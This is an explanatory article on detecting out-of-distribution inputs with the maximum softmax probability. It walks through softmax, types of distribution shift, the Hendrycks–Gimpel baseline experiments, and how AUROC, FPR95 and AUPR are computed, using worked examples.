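# Measuring out-of-distribution detection with the AUROC of maximum softmax probability

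## Classifiers, softmax probabilities and out-of-distribution inputs

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs drawn from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Most work on it concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. People who deploy a classifier rarely control what inputs it receives. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject these, but without a way to detect them it labels each one as some dish. The paper also mentions self-driving cars, which should warn the driver and hand over control when something appears on the road that was absent from training.

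One of the simplest out-of-distribution detectors uses only the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC, which measures how well this probability ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. How the classifier computes its probabilities affects which unfamiliar inputs the detector can catch.

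### From a photo to a probability

Suppose a neural network that classifies images as cat, dog or horse is given a photo of a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) splits the computation into a feature extractor and a classification layer. The extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Training adjusts the extractor so that the features help separate the three classes. Real networks compute hundreds or thousands of features, but this example uses two, with values of 2.0 and 0.5 for the photo.

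For each class, the classification layer multiplies each feature by that class's weight for it and adds up the results. Real layers also add a constant, which this example leaves out. If the weights are (1, 2) for cat, (1, −2) for dog and (−0.5, 2) for horse, the sum for cat is 1 × 2.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.0, and the sums for dog and horse are 1.0 and 0.0. These sums are called logits. They can be negative or far above one, so they are not yet probabilities.

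The softmax function makes the conversion. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| horse | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| sum | | 23.80 | 1.000 |

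The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and 0.844 is the photo's maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives −2, −4 and −5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(−5) cancels from the numerator and denominator. An input that scores poorly on all three classes can therefore get the same 0.844 as an input that scores well on cat.

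### Why "none of these" has no place

A softmax classifier's probabilities sum to one because its designers assumed that exactly one class is correct. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, contrasts this multi-class setting with multi-label classification, where several classes may be correct at once. Each class then gets an independent probability, and the probabilities need not sum to one. The softmax classifier's 0.844 is best read as the probability it assigns to cat given that the input is a cat, a dog or a horse.

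That condition is the closed-set assumption. In Valdenegro-Toro's version, the training, validation and test data contain a fixed set of classes and no others exist. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) give a slightly stronger version in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which rules out unfamiliar dogs as well as airplanes.

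Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a picture of an airplane. The network computes a logit for each class, and the softmax converts the two logits into probabilities that sum to one, so the model must label the airplane as a cat or a dog. Logits of 0.2 and −0.1 would give a 57 percent probability of cat, while logits of 4 and 1 would give 95 percent. The lower probability is not guaranteed to be the usual result because, as Li and colleagues point out, the airplane may contain some of the features that separate cats from dogs while looking like neither.

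An obvious fix is to add an extra class for everything else. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, object that nobody can train on all possible examples of unknown objects. In a small test, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and then tested it on further classes of object. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. So an "other" class covers roughly the kinds of object it was trained on. That may be enough where the likely out-of-distribution inputs are known in advance, but it is not much help where they aren't, such as on an open road.

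Bendale and Boult replaced the softmax with OpenMax, which measures how far an input lies from the typical pattern of each class in the layer just before the softmax, and moves some of the probability to an "unknown" class. The probabilities of the known classes can then sum to less than one. Removing the sum-to-one constraint does not guarantee that out-of-distribution inputs can be detected, because if the features of an airplane match those of a cat, any output computed from those features will match too.

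### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, and the kinds of shift

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Researchers have only a sample from the training distribution, so the OOD inputs in benchmarks usually come from another dataset.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the two kinds of distribution shift that matter most. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training, such as the airplane shown to the cat and dog classifier. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a model trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs, where "dog" is still the right label.

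The formal definitions are less tidy. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in the probability of the label given the input, with the distribution of inputs unchanged. Taken literally, this leaves a detector with nothing to detect, since the images would be distributed as before. Yang and colleagues give a more usable definition, in which a change in the classes comes with a change in the inputs.

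Researchers disagree on whether a drawing of a dog counts as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for OOD detection, treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them. Yang and colleagues call detecting semantic shift the mainstream of the field but allow for exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, a hospital may want a model that declines to classify any scan that departs from its training data, even if the disease in the scan is one of the model's classes.

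OOD inputs are also divided by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near-OOD, being a new animal in a familiar sort of picture, and a house number is far-OOD. They also think the word "near" is misleading, because an unusual photo of an ape is even closer to the training data and the benchmarks leave such photos out. The boundary between near and far is not sharply defined. Valdenegro-Toro defines it by distance in feature space, which would make it depend on the network that computes the features, but in practice benchmark builders assign whole datasets to one side or the other.

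### A dog of an unfamiliar breed

Suppose the training set for the cat and dog classifier contains labradors and poodles but no greyhounds, and the classifier is then given a greyhound. Valdenegro-Toro counts the missing breeds as OOD because they fall into a gap in the training data. Jaeger and colleagues count an unseen breed as covariate shift because the animal still belongs to one of the training categories, which would make the greyhound ID under the rule in *COOkeD*. They agree on the facts but disagree about what the classifier should be able to do. Yang and colleagues make this explicit in their second definition of OOD inputs, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

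The same photo can be semantic shift for one classifier and not for another, depending on their lists of classes. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), a paper on recognising the styles of monuments, mentions a classifier of common dog breeds that receives a breed absent from its training. If that breed is the greyhound, the photo is semantic shift by any definition, because the greyhound is a new class and the classifier has no correct label for it.

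ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photos, shows how much this matters in practice, because some of its classes are as narrow as "hammerhead shark" and "great white shark". In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) went back to the 50,000 validation images of its 1,000-class version, which OOD benchmarks routinely use as the ID side. An earlier relabelling project had failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators checked each of these using a language model's description, a reverse image search and a list of easily confused classes. They found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes and 962 belonged to one of them, but they could not commit to a label for the remaining 980. More than half of the 655 showed a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed.

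If careful people with that much help leave well over a third of the doubtful cases unresolved, the line between ID and OOD is partly a convention that each benchmark's designers have to choose. A detector that flags the greyhound is correct under one convention and raises a false alarm under the other.

### Two reasons to be unsure

A classifier can spread its probability over several classes for different reasons. One is that the input fits more than one class. A hastily written 4 may look just as much like a 9, and two people may label it differently. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself, so a larger training set does not reduce it where the classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data reduces it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. It does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats,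 and adding more cats to the training set fixes this.

There is a standard way to separate the two, and Li and colleagues set it out. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. Instead of one network, take many that fit the training data about equally well. Then

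entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between the networks

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy is the aleatoric part and the disagreement (formally, the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters) is the epistemic part.

For example, suppose two networks each classify two photos as cat or dog. On the first photo, both networks give cat 0.5 and dog 0.5. On the second, one network gives cat 0.99 and the other gives dog 0.99. The average prediction for each photo is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. On the first photo, each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. On the second, each network's prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so about 0.08 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and the other 0.92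 bits are epistemic.

With a single network, the disagreement term is always zero. A softmax output of 0.5 and 0.5 could result from an ambiguous photo or from training on only ten pictures, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which. Valdenegro-Toro expects epistemic uncertainty to rise outside the training data and recommends it for OOD detection. Li and colleagues reply that both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty concern which known class is right, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

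### The image datasets

A few collections of images turn up in nearly every experiment on the subject.

- MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, in ten classes from 0 to 9.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.
- CIFAR-100 has photos of the same size in a hundred narrower classes, porcupine and keyboard among them, which fall into twenty super-classes.
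- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of small colour images of digits cut from photos of house numbers.
- ImageNet, in the 1,000-class version known as ImageNet-1k, consists of larger photos of animals, plants, objects and scenes.

A dataset is OOD only relative to the data a classifier was trained on. A common experiment is to train a classifier on CIFAR-10 and use SVHN as the OOD data, and Jaeger and colleagues use each of several datasets in both roles. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 usually counts as a near-OOD test, and MNIST against CIFAR-10 as a far-OOD test. Researchers can also split a single dataset, for example by training on six of the MNIST digits and treating the other four as unknowns. Research on open-set recognition usually uses such splits, though Yang and colleagues consider it the same problem as OOD detection.

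Splitting one dataset has the advantage that the held-out classes look much like the rest, whereas two separate datasets tend to differ in both classes and style. Wang and colleagues criticize tests that pair ImageNet with Places, a collection of scene photos, for this reason, and Rozumnyi and colleagues add that a detector can use the difference in style. A good result on such a pair may therefore come partly from differences in how the photos were taken.

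## The highest class probability as a detection score

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a simple detector of out-of-distribution inputs and tested it on images, text and speech.

### The score and the threshold

The detection score of an input x is its MSP,

s(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

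where p(y = k | x) is the softmax probability of class k. To get a decision from the score, the user picks a threshold t. The detector accepts x as ID if s(x) is at least t, and otherwise rejects it as OOD. An accepted input keeps the label that the classifier predicted.

With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the cat photo from the previous section, but it also accepts the airplane if the classifier is 95 percent sure that it is a cat. With K classes, the score is always at least 1/K, because the probabilities sum to one and the largest must be at least their average. The lowest possible score is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten, so a threshold that works for one classifier may be useless for another.

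The method needs only a trained classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) classes it as a post-hoc detector, a type that leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged and needs no examples of OOD inputs in advance. The method dates from 2016, but a year earlier Bendale and Boult had published OpenMax, which also rejects inputs whose highest probability is too low, though only after adjusting the probabilities.

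### Testing the score, step by step

1. Take a trained classifier and freeze it, so that nothing in the test changes its weights.
2. Run ID test inputs through it. These must be inputs that the classifier did not see in training, because it is usually more accurate and more confident on those it did.
3. Run a set of OOD inputs through it, after converting them to the format the classifier expects.
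4. For each input, keep the highest probability and discard everything else, including the predicted class.
5. Label each score 1 if the input was ID and 0 if it was OOD.
6. Compute the AUROC from the scores and labels. It equals the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID input has the higher score, with ties counting one half.

The labels in step 5 serve only for grading, and no step requires a threshold.

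*MNIST Softmax Stats*, a copy of Hendrycks and Gimpel's handwritten-digit code and its output, follows these steps closely. After training, the network made almost no errors on its training digits but got 1.48 percent of the 10,000 test digits wrong. One of the OOD sets was Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, which the code shrinks to the size of the digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel decided by eye which alphabets counted as unfamiliar, and kept only 15 because the others "have characters which look like digits".

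### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to catch classifiers that fail silently, making mistakes with high confidence and no warning. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a classifier so confident in a wrong medical diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection. Some of those researchers had also seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. The paper suggested that a single method that worked on speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would inspire confidence, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested theirs in all three areas.

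The classifiers were ordinary ones with no training in detection. The MNIST network had three layers of 256 neurons. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a wide residual network, a much deeper design for images. Simple linear classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative and newsgroup posts by subject, and a one-layer network sorted Reuters news stories. A recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step), trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, labeled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

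The table gives some of their OOD results in percent. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50, and a perfect ranking would give 100.

| ID data | OOD data | Mean MSP on OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photos of scenes) | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 56 | 91 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (characters in printed typefaces) | 92 | 85 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91 | 90 |
| film reviews | product reviews | 62 | 95 |
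| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65 | 75 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other Reuters subjects | 72 | 92 |
| newswire | tweets | 81 | 80 |
| newswire | weblogs | 93 | 61 |

The score did better than chance on every test, but by very different margins. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 90 and above is excellent. On that scale, the newsgroups result would be fair and the weblog result would be poor.

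A good AUROC requires confidence to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, so low confidence on OOD inputs alone is not enough. The five held-out newsgroups had a mean top probability of 65 percent, lower than the 72 percent for the SUN scenes, but their AUROC was 20 points worse, presumably because the newsgroup classifier was also less confident on its familiar subjects. The held-out newsgroups come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so differences in style gave the detector little help. A shared source does not by itself make the task hard, though, since the Reuters test also splits a single collection and its AUROC reached 92.

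Several of these tests involve covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. A product review is still positive or negative, and a noun in a weblog is still a noun. The tagger's 93 percent confidence on weblog words may be largely justified, and Hendrycks and Gimpel mark the weblogs as unusually close to the training data. The AUROC of 61 on weblogs is therefore weak evidence against the method. The AUROC of 75 on newsgroups is more worrying, because the classifier has no correct label for the subjects of those posts.

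### How 91 percent confidence on noise can still rank well

In a Gaussian noise image, each pixel is an independent random number from a bell curve. These images look nothing like digits, but the MNIST classifier gave them a mean top probability of 91 percent. The AUROC on the same test was still 90 percent.

Both figures can be right because the classifier is even more confident on real digits. In *MNIST Softmax Stats*, which records a slightly different training run, the mean top probability was 99.5 percent on test digits and 91.7 percent on noise. A made-up example with four images of each kind shows the effect:

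| | Top probabilities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| digits | 0.9999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.97 | 0.992 |
| noise | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.91 |

There are 16 ways to pair a digit with a noise image. The digit has the higher score in 15 of them, and the exception is the digit at 0.97 paired with the noise image at 0.99. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 94 percent, even though the noise images' scores average 0.91.

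Using such a ranking requires a well-chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 accepts three of the four noise images, while a threshold of 0.96 accepts only one and still accepts every digit. Someone who chose 0.9 because it seemed strict would conclude that the method does not work.

Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax probabilities correspond poorly to confidence when read directly, but that comparing them with the probabilities of typical ID inputs is often enough for detection. A score can rank inputs well without meeting the stricter goal of Amodei and colleagues, who wanted a speech system to be well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, so that its probabilities would match how often it was right.

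The noise result also depends on how strong the noise is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn in a code comment that detection fails if the noise is a hundred times stronger, though they consider such inputs unrealistic.

The AUROC also depends on the network. In the first version of the paper, from October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that their CIFAR-10 classifier gave Gaussian noise a mean top probability of 98 percent, with an AUROC of 84. For the final version, they trained a network twice as wide for 50 passes through the data instead of 31. The mean top probability on noise fell to 77 percent and the AUROC rose to 97. For the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on SUN images, the AUROC rose from 80 to 91. Both versions used the same detection score, so the gains of 13 and 11 points came from the classifier alone. This supports their advice that researchers with a new detector should compute the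 baseline on their own classifiers instead of copying the published numbers.

### Detecting the classifier's mistakes

The other half of the study used no OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel divided the ordinary test inputs into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and measured how well the same score separated the two groups. This is error detection, with the correctly classified inputs as the positive class.

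| Task | Classifier's error rate | Mean MSP on errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69 | 86 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 80 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 66 | 87 |
| film reviews | 11.9 | 74 | 82 |
| 15 newsgroups | 7.31 | 53 | 89 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2.53 | 77 | 89 |
| newswire tagging | 3.68 | 71 | 96 |

On the three image datasets, the AUROC falls as the error rate rises. This does not hold across all tasks, since the Reuters classifier makes fewer errors than the newswire tagger but its errors are harder to detect. When Hendrycks and Gimpel replaced their image networks, the AUROC for detecting errors changed much less than the AUROC for detecting noise, and on CIFAR-10 it was 93 in both versions of the paper.

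Both halves of the study rest on the observation that correct predictions tend to have higher top probabilities than wrong predictions or predictions on OOD inputs. This does not establish how errors compare with OOD inputs. On MNIST, the classifier was more confident on average about noise than about the digits it misread, with mean top probabilities of 91 percent and 86 percent.

### Which ID inputs count

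Because misclassified ID inputs tend to get low scores, including them among the positives lowers the AUROC for OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel are inconsistent about whether they included them. They say the positives are the correctly classified test examples when they describe the method, but in the section on images they say they used all test examples.

Suppose the classifier labeled all four digits in the example above correctly, and add a fifth that it misclassifies with a top probability of 0.85. The fifth digit scores higher than only one noise image, the one at 0.80. Digits now score higher in 16 of the 20 digit-noise pairs, so the AUROC drops from 94 to 80 percent, even though the classifier and the noise images are the same.

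In general, if a is the classifier's accuracy on the ID test inputs, then

AUROC(all ID) = a × AUROC(correct ID) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID)

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.80.

Including misclassified examples makes little difference to the AUROC when the classifier is accurate. For noise images, *MNIST Softmax Stats* gets an AUROC of 88.3 with all the digits and 89.1 with only the correctly classified ones. Solving the formula for the remaining term gives about 33 percent for the misclassified digits, so a misclassified digit outscores a random noise image only about a third of the time. That is worse than chance, but these digits are too rare to change the overall AUROC much.

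Whether to include misclassified ID images matters more on harder datasets. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the MSP separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7. For a classifier with 76 percent accuracy, the combined AUROC would be about 85, so leaving out the misclassified images would raise it by more than five points. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every detector tested on CIFAR-10 was also much better at telling OOD inputs from correctly classified images than from misclassified ones.

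Hendrycks and Gimpel's published figures probably count only the correctly classified examples. For all five MNIST tests in the first version, the printed AUROC matches the code's "correct examples" output after rounding, while the output for all digits would round to a different number in four of the five. The CIFAR results also suggest this. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, so with equally many noise images the ID share should be the same for both. The paper gives 49 percent for CIFAR-10 and 43 percent for CIFAR-100, which is consistent with leaving out the many CIFAR-100 images that the network misclassified.

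A detector in use receives both kinds of ID input and cannot distinguish them, so the AUROC for all ID inputs is closer to what its users would experience. If one paper includes all ID inputs and another includes only one kind, their AUROCs measure different quantities.

### Speech, and a detector that did better

For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network on TIMIT, a collection of English recordings, to transcribe phones, the basic sounds of speech. At most moments, such a network gives nearly all the probability to a "blank" symbol, with brief spikes for actual phones, so the top probability is high whatever the recording contains. Hendrycks and Gimpel dropped the blank's logit before computing the score. They did not test error detection, because a transcript can be partly wrong.

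They then mixed in background noise from airports, restaurants, trains and similar places at 30 percent volume. A person could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's transcripts had more than twice as many mistakes. The AUROC was between 98 and 100 for all eight kinds of noise, and 85 for recordings of Chinese speech.

Detection was worse with a simpler network that classified one short slice of sound at a time. Noise hardly affected this network's accuracy, with an error rate of 29.7 percent on clean speech and 30.4 percent on distorted speech. Its probabilities hardly changed either, and the AUROC averaged 80, with a low of 68 for restaurant noise. The MSP can reveal a change in the input only if the change alters the classifier's highest probability. This limitation matters to someone who wants to detect a failing microphone, but someone who only wants correct labels has little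 reason to reject noisy speech that the network handles as well as clean speech.

To detect such inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel built an "abnormality module". They trained the classifier together with a decoder, a set of extra layers that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal features. They then froze both and trained a small scoring network on clean and deliberately distorted inputs. This network takes the softmax probabilities and the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, and outputs a score for how normal the input is.

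The module raised the average AUROC on the simpler speech network from 80 to 97. It was trained on speech distorted with artificial white, brown and pink noise, so it also worked on kinds of noise that were absent from its training. On MNIST it raised the average from 93 to 100, after training on digits that were blurred, rotated or overlaid with Gaussian noise. One of the MNIST test sets was itself Gaussian noise, so the high score there is less surprising, but the module did equally well on printed characters and photos. Hendrycks and Gimpel say that the module beats the baseline on some tasks but not all, although it does so in every comparison in their tables.

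The module needs extra layers, extra training and a supply of distorted examples, whereas the classifier already computes the MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017, and the MSP, rather than the module, became the field's standard point of comparison. In their 2021 survey, Salehi and colleagues, including Hendrycks, credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describe its baseline as still "nontrivial to surpass". However, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the score as strong on small datasets but poor at scaling to ImageNet, where Krumpl and colleagues also found it among the lower-ranked of 21 detectors.

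## What the area under the ROC curve measures

The AUROC figures in the previous section came from comparing pairs of ID and OOD inputs. The name refers to the area under a curve that shows how a detector performs at every possible threshold. Both methods give the same number, and the reason they do explains most of the measure's properties.

### Building the curve

With ID as the positive class, an ID input that the detector accepts is a true positive, and an OOD input that it accepts is a false positive. Readers who know medical tests may expect the opposite, since a positive test there usually means that something is wrong. At a threshold t,

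true positive rate (TPR) = ID inputs scoring at least t / all ID inputs

false positive rate (FPR) = OOD inputs scoring at least t / all OOD inputs

Suppose a test set has four ID inputs, with scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs, with scores of 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. A threshold above 0.99 accepts nothing, so both rates start at zero. Lowering the threshold to each score in turn lets in one more input at a time:

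| Threshold | Newly accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | ID | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97 | OOD | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | ID | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | ID | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | OOD | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | ID | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | OOD | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | OOD | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by a quarter for each ID input the detector accepts and right by a quarter for each OOD input it accepts. The detector first accepts all four ID inputs at a threshold of 0.60, where it also accepts half of the OOD inputs.

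The area under this staircase consists of four columns, one for each step to the right. Each is 0.25 wide, and their heights are 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. This is the AUROC, which many papers report as a percentage.

### Why the area is a share of pairs

Each column belongs to one OOD input. Its height is the TPR when the threshold reaches that input's score, which is the share of ID inputs that score higher. Only one of the four ID inputs scores above 0.97, so the first column has a height of 1/4. Three score above 0.70, and all four score above 0.55 and 0.40. The ID input therefore has the higher score in 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12 of the 16 ID-OOD pairs, and 12/16 is again 0.75.

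The same argument works for any test set. The area is the average, over all OOD inputs, of the share of ID inputs that score higher. As the test set grows, this average approaches a probability:

AUROC = P(ID score > OOD score) + ½ P(ID score = OOD score)

The second term covers ties. Suppose the OOD input at 0.70 had scored 0.60, the same as the lowest ID input. A threshold of 0.60 then accepts both inputs at once, and the curve moves diagonally up and to the right. The diagonal cuts the corner of the staircase in half, so the tied pair adds half as much area as a pair in which the ID input scores higher. The AUROC becomes 12.5/16, or 0.78.

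How one counts ties can matter a great deal when the scores are coarse. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) describe a reader who rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs, and in 310 of them both scans got the same rating. The area is 0.893 with half credit for ties, 0.84 with no credit and 0.95 with full credit. MSPs with many decimal places rarely tie unless the computer rounds them.

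Hanley and McNeil also describe an experiment that gives the area a more direct meaning. A person looks at many pairs of scans, one normal and one abnormal, and says which is which. The share of right answers estimates the area under the curve. Similarly, an OOD detector would be given one familiar and one unfamiliar photo and would pick the one with the higher MSP as familiar. This is easier than what most detectors have to do, because in use their inputs arrive one at a time.

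The number of pairs in which the ID input scores higher, with ties counted as half, is the Mann–Whitney statistic U, so the AUROC is U divided by the total number of pairs. Sorting all the scores and ranking them from the lowest up gives U without comparing every pair, which would take 100 million comparisons for 10,000 inputs of each kind. In the example, the ID inputs have ranks 3, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 22. The lowest possible sum for four inputs is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and U is the difference, 12.

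The Wilcoxon rank-sum test checks whether an AUROC differs from chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that every result in their study was highly significant by this test. With large test sets, however, even a small difference from chance can be significant, and the AUROC of 61 on weblogs was significant too.

### One, one half, and less

An AUROC of 1 means that every ID input scores above every OOD input, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. Random scores give about 0.5, since either input in a pair of one ID and one OOD input is then equally likely to score higher.

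Scores can contain information about whether an input is ID or OOD even when the AUROC is 0.5. Suppose all the ID inputs score between 0.7 and 0.8, while half of the OOD inputs score above 0.9 and the other half below 0.6. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet a rule that accepts only scores from 0.7 to 0.8 would separate the two groups perfectly. The AUROC measures whether *higher* scores go with ID inputs, which is what a detector with a single threshold relies on.

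An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score higher than in-distribution inputs. For example, the misread digits in the previous section had an AUROC of about 0.33 against noise. Reversing the score would turn 0.33 into 0.67, but someone who does this after looking at the result has used the OOD test inputs to design the detector. The reversed score may well fail on another kind of OOD input.

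### What leaves the AUROC unchanged

The count of pairs depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing change to the score, such as squaring the MSP or taking its logarithm, leaves the AUROC unchanged. In the example, squaring turns 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.60 into 0.36, but the eight inputs stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.75. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence of good calibration, because an increasing function could distort every probability without changing the AUROC.

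The change has to apply to the finished score. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax can change the order of the inputs.

The ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set does not affect the AUROC either, because the TPR uses only the ID inputs and the FPR uses only the OOD inputs. If the example had ten copies of each OOD input, there would be 160 pairs, the ID input would score higher in 120 of them, and the AUROC would still be 0.75. With real data, the added OOD inputs would be new ones instead of copies, so the AUROC would change a little by chance, but it would not tend to rise or fall. Researchers can thus compare AUROCs from test sets with different ratios, although the ratio matters a great deal to anyone who uses the detector.

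### The false positive rate at 95 percent

FPR95 describes a single point on the ROC curve. The tester picks the highest threshold that accepts at least 95 percent of the ID inputs and reports the percentage of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold. A lower FPR95 is better. With 10,000 ID test inputs, the threshold is the 9,500th highest ID score. In the example, accepting three of the four ID inputs is not enough, so the threshold drops to 0.60 and FPR95 is 50 percent.

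FPR95 is sensitive to a few hard ID inputs because the lowest ID scores set the threshold. If the ID input at 0.60 had scored 0.50, FPR95 would rise from 50 to 75 percent, while the AUROC would lose only one of 16 pairs and fall from 0.75 to 0.69. The ID test inputs determine the threshold, so the researcher does not have to choose it. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection in graphs (networks of linked items), lists FPR95 among the measures that are independent of the threshold, which is less accurate. Like the AUROC, FPR95 comes from the ROC curve, so a strictly increasing change of the score does not affect it.

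### The area under the precision-recall curve

The AUPR comes from a different curve. Recall is another name for the TPR. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are ID:

precision = accepted ID inputs / all accepted inputs

A common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is to average the precision each time the threshold reaches an ID input. In the example, the ID inputs are first, third, fourth and sixth from the top, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and their average is 0.77.

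Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under it (AUPR). *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an extreme case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where straight lines produce an area of 0.50 and the correct value is 0.031. Two programs can therefore report different AUPRs for the same scores if only one of them uses straight lines.

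Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how common the positive class is, because precision is calculated from counts of both groups. With ten copies of each OOD input, the four precision values become 1/1, 2/12, 3/13 and 4/24, and the AUPR falls from 0.77 to 0.39, although the detector is no worse. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives, so it also falls, from 0.50 to 0.09. An AUPR means little without that baseline, and Hendrycks and Gimpel print it next to each result.

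The AUROC and the AUPR can also rank two detectors differently. Davis and Goadrich construct two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One puts over half of the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPR of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPR of only 0.038. They also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below the other's, its precision-recall curve is nowhere below the other's either, so the two measures can conflict only when the ROC curves cross.

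### Which class is positive

Many researchers treat OOD inputs as the positive class because those are what a detector looks for. For instance, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines the true positive rate as the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags and the false positive rate as the share of ID inputs that it flags.

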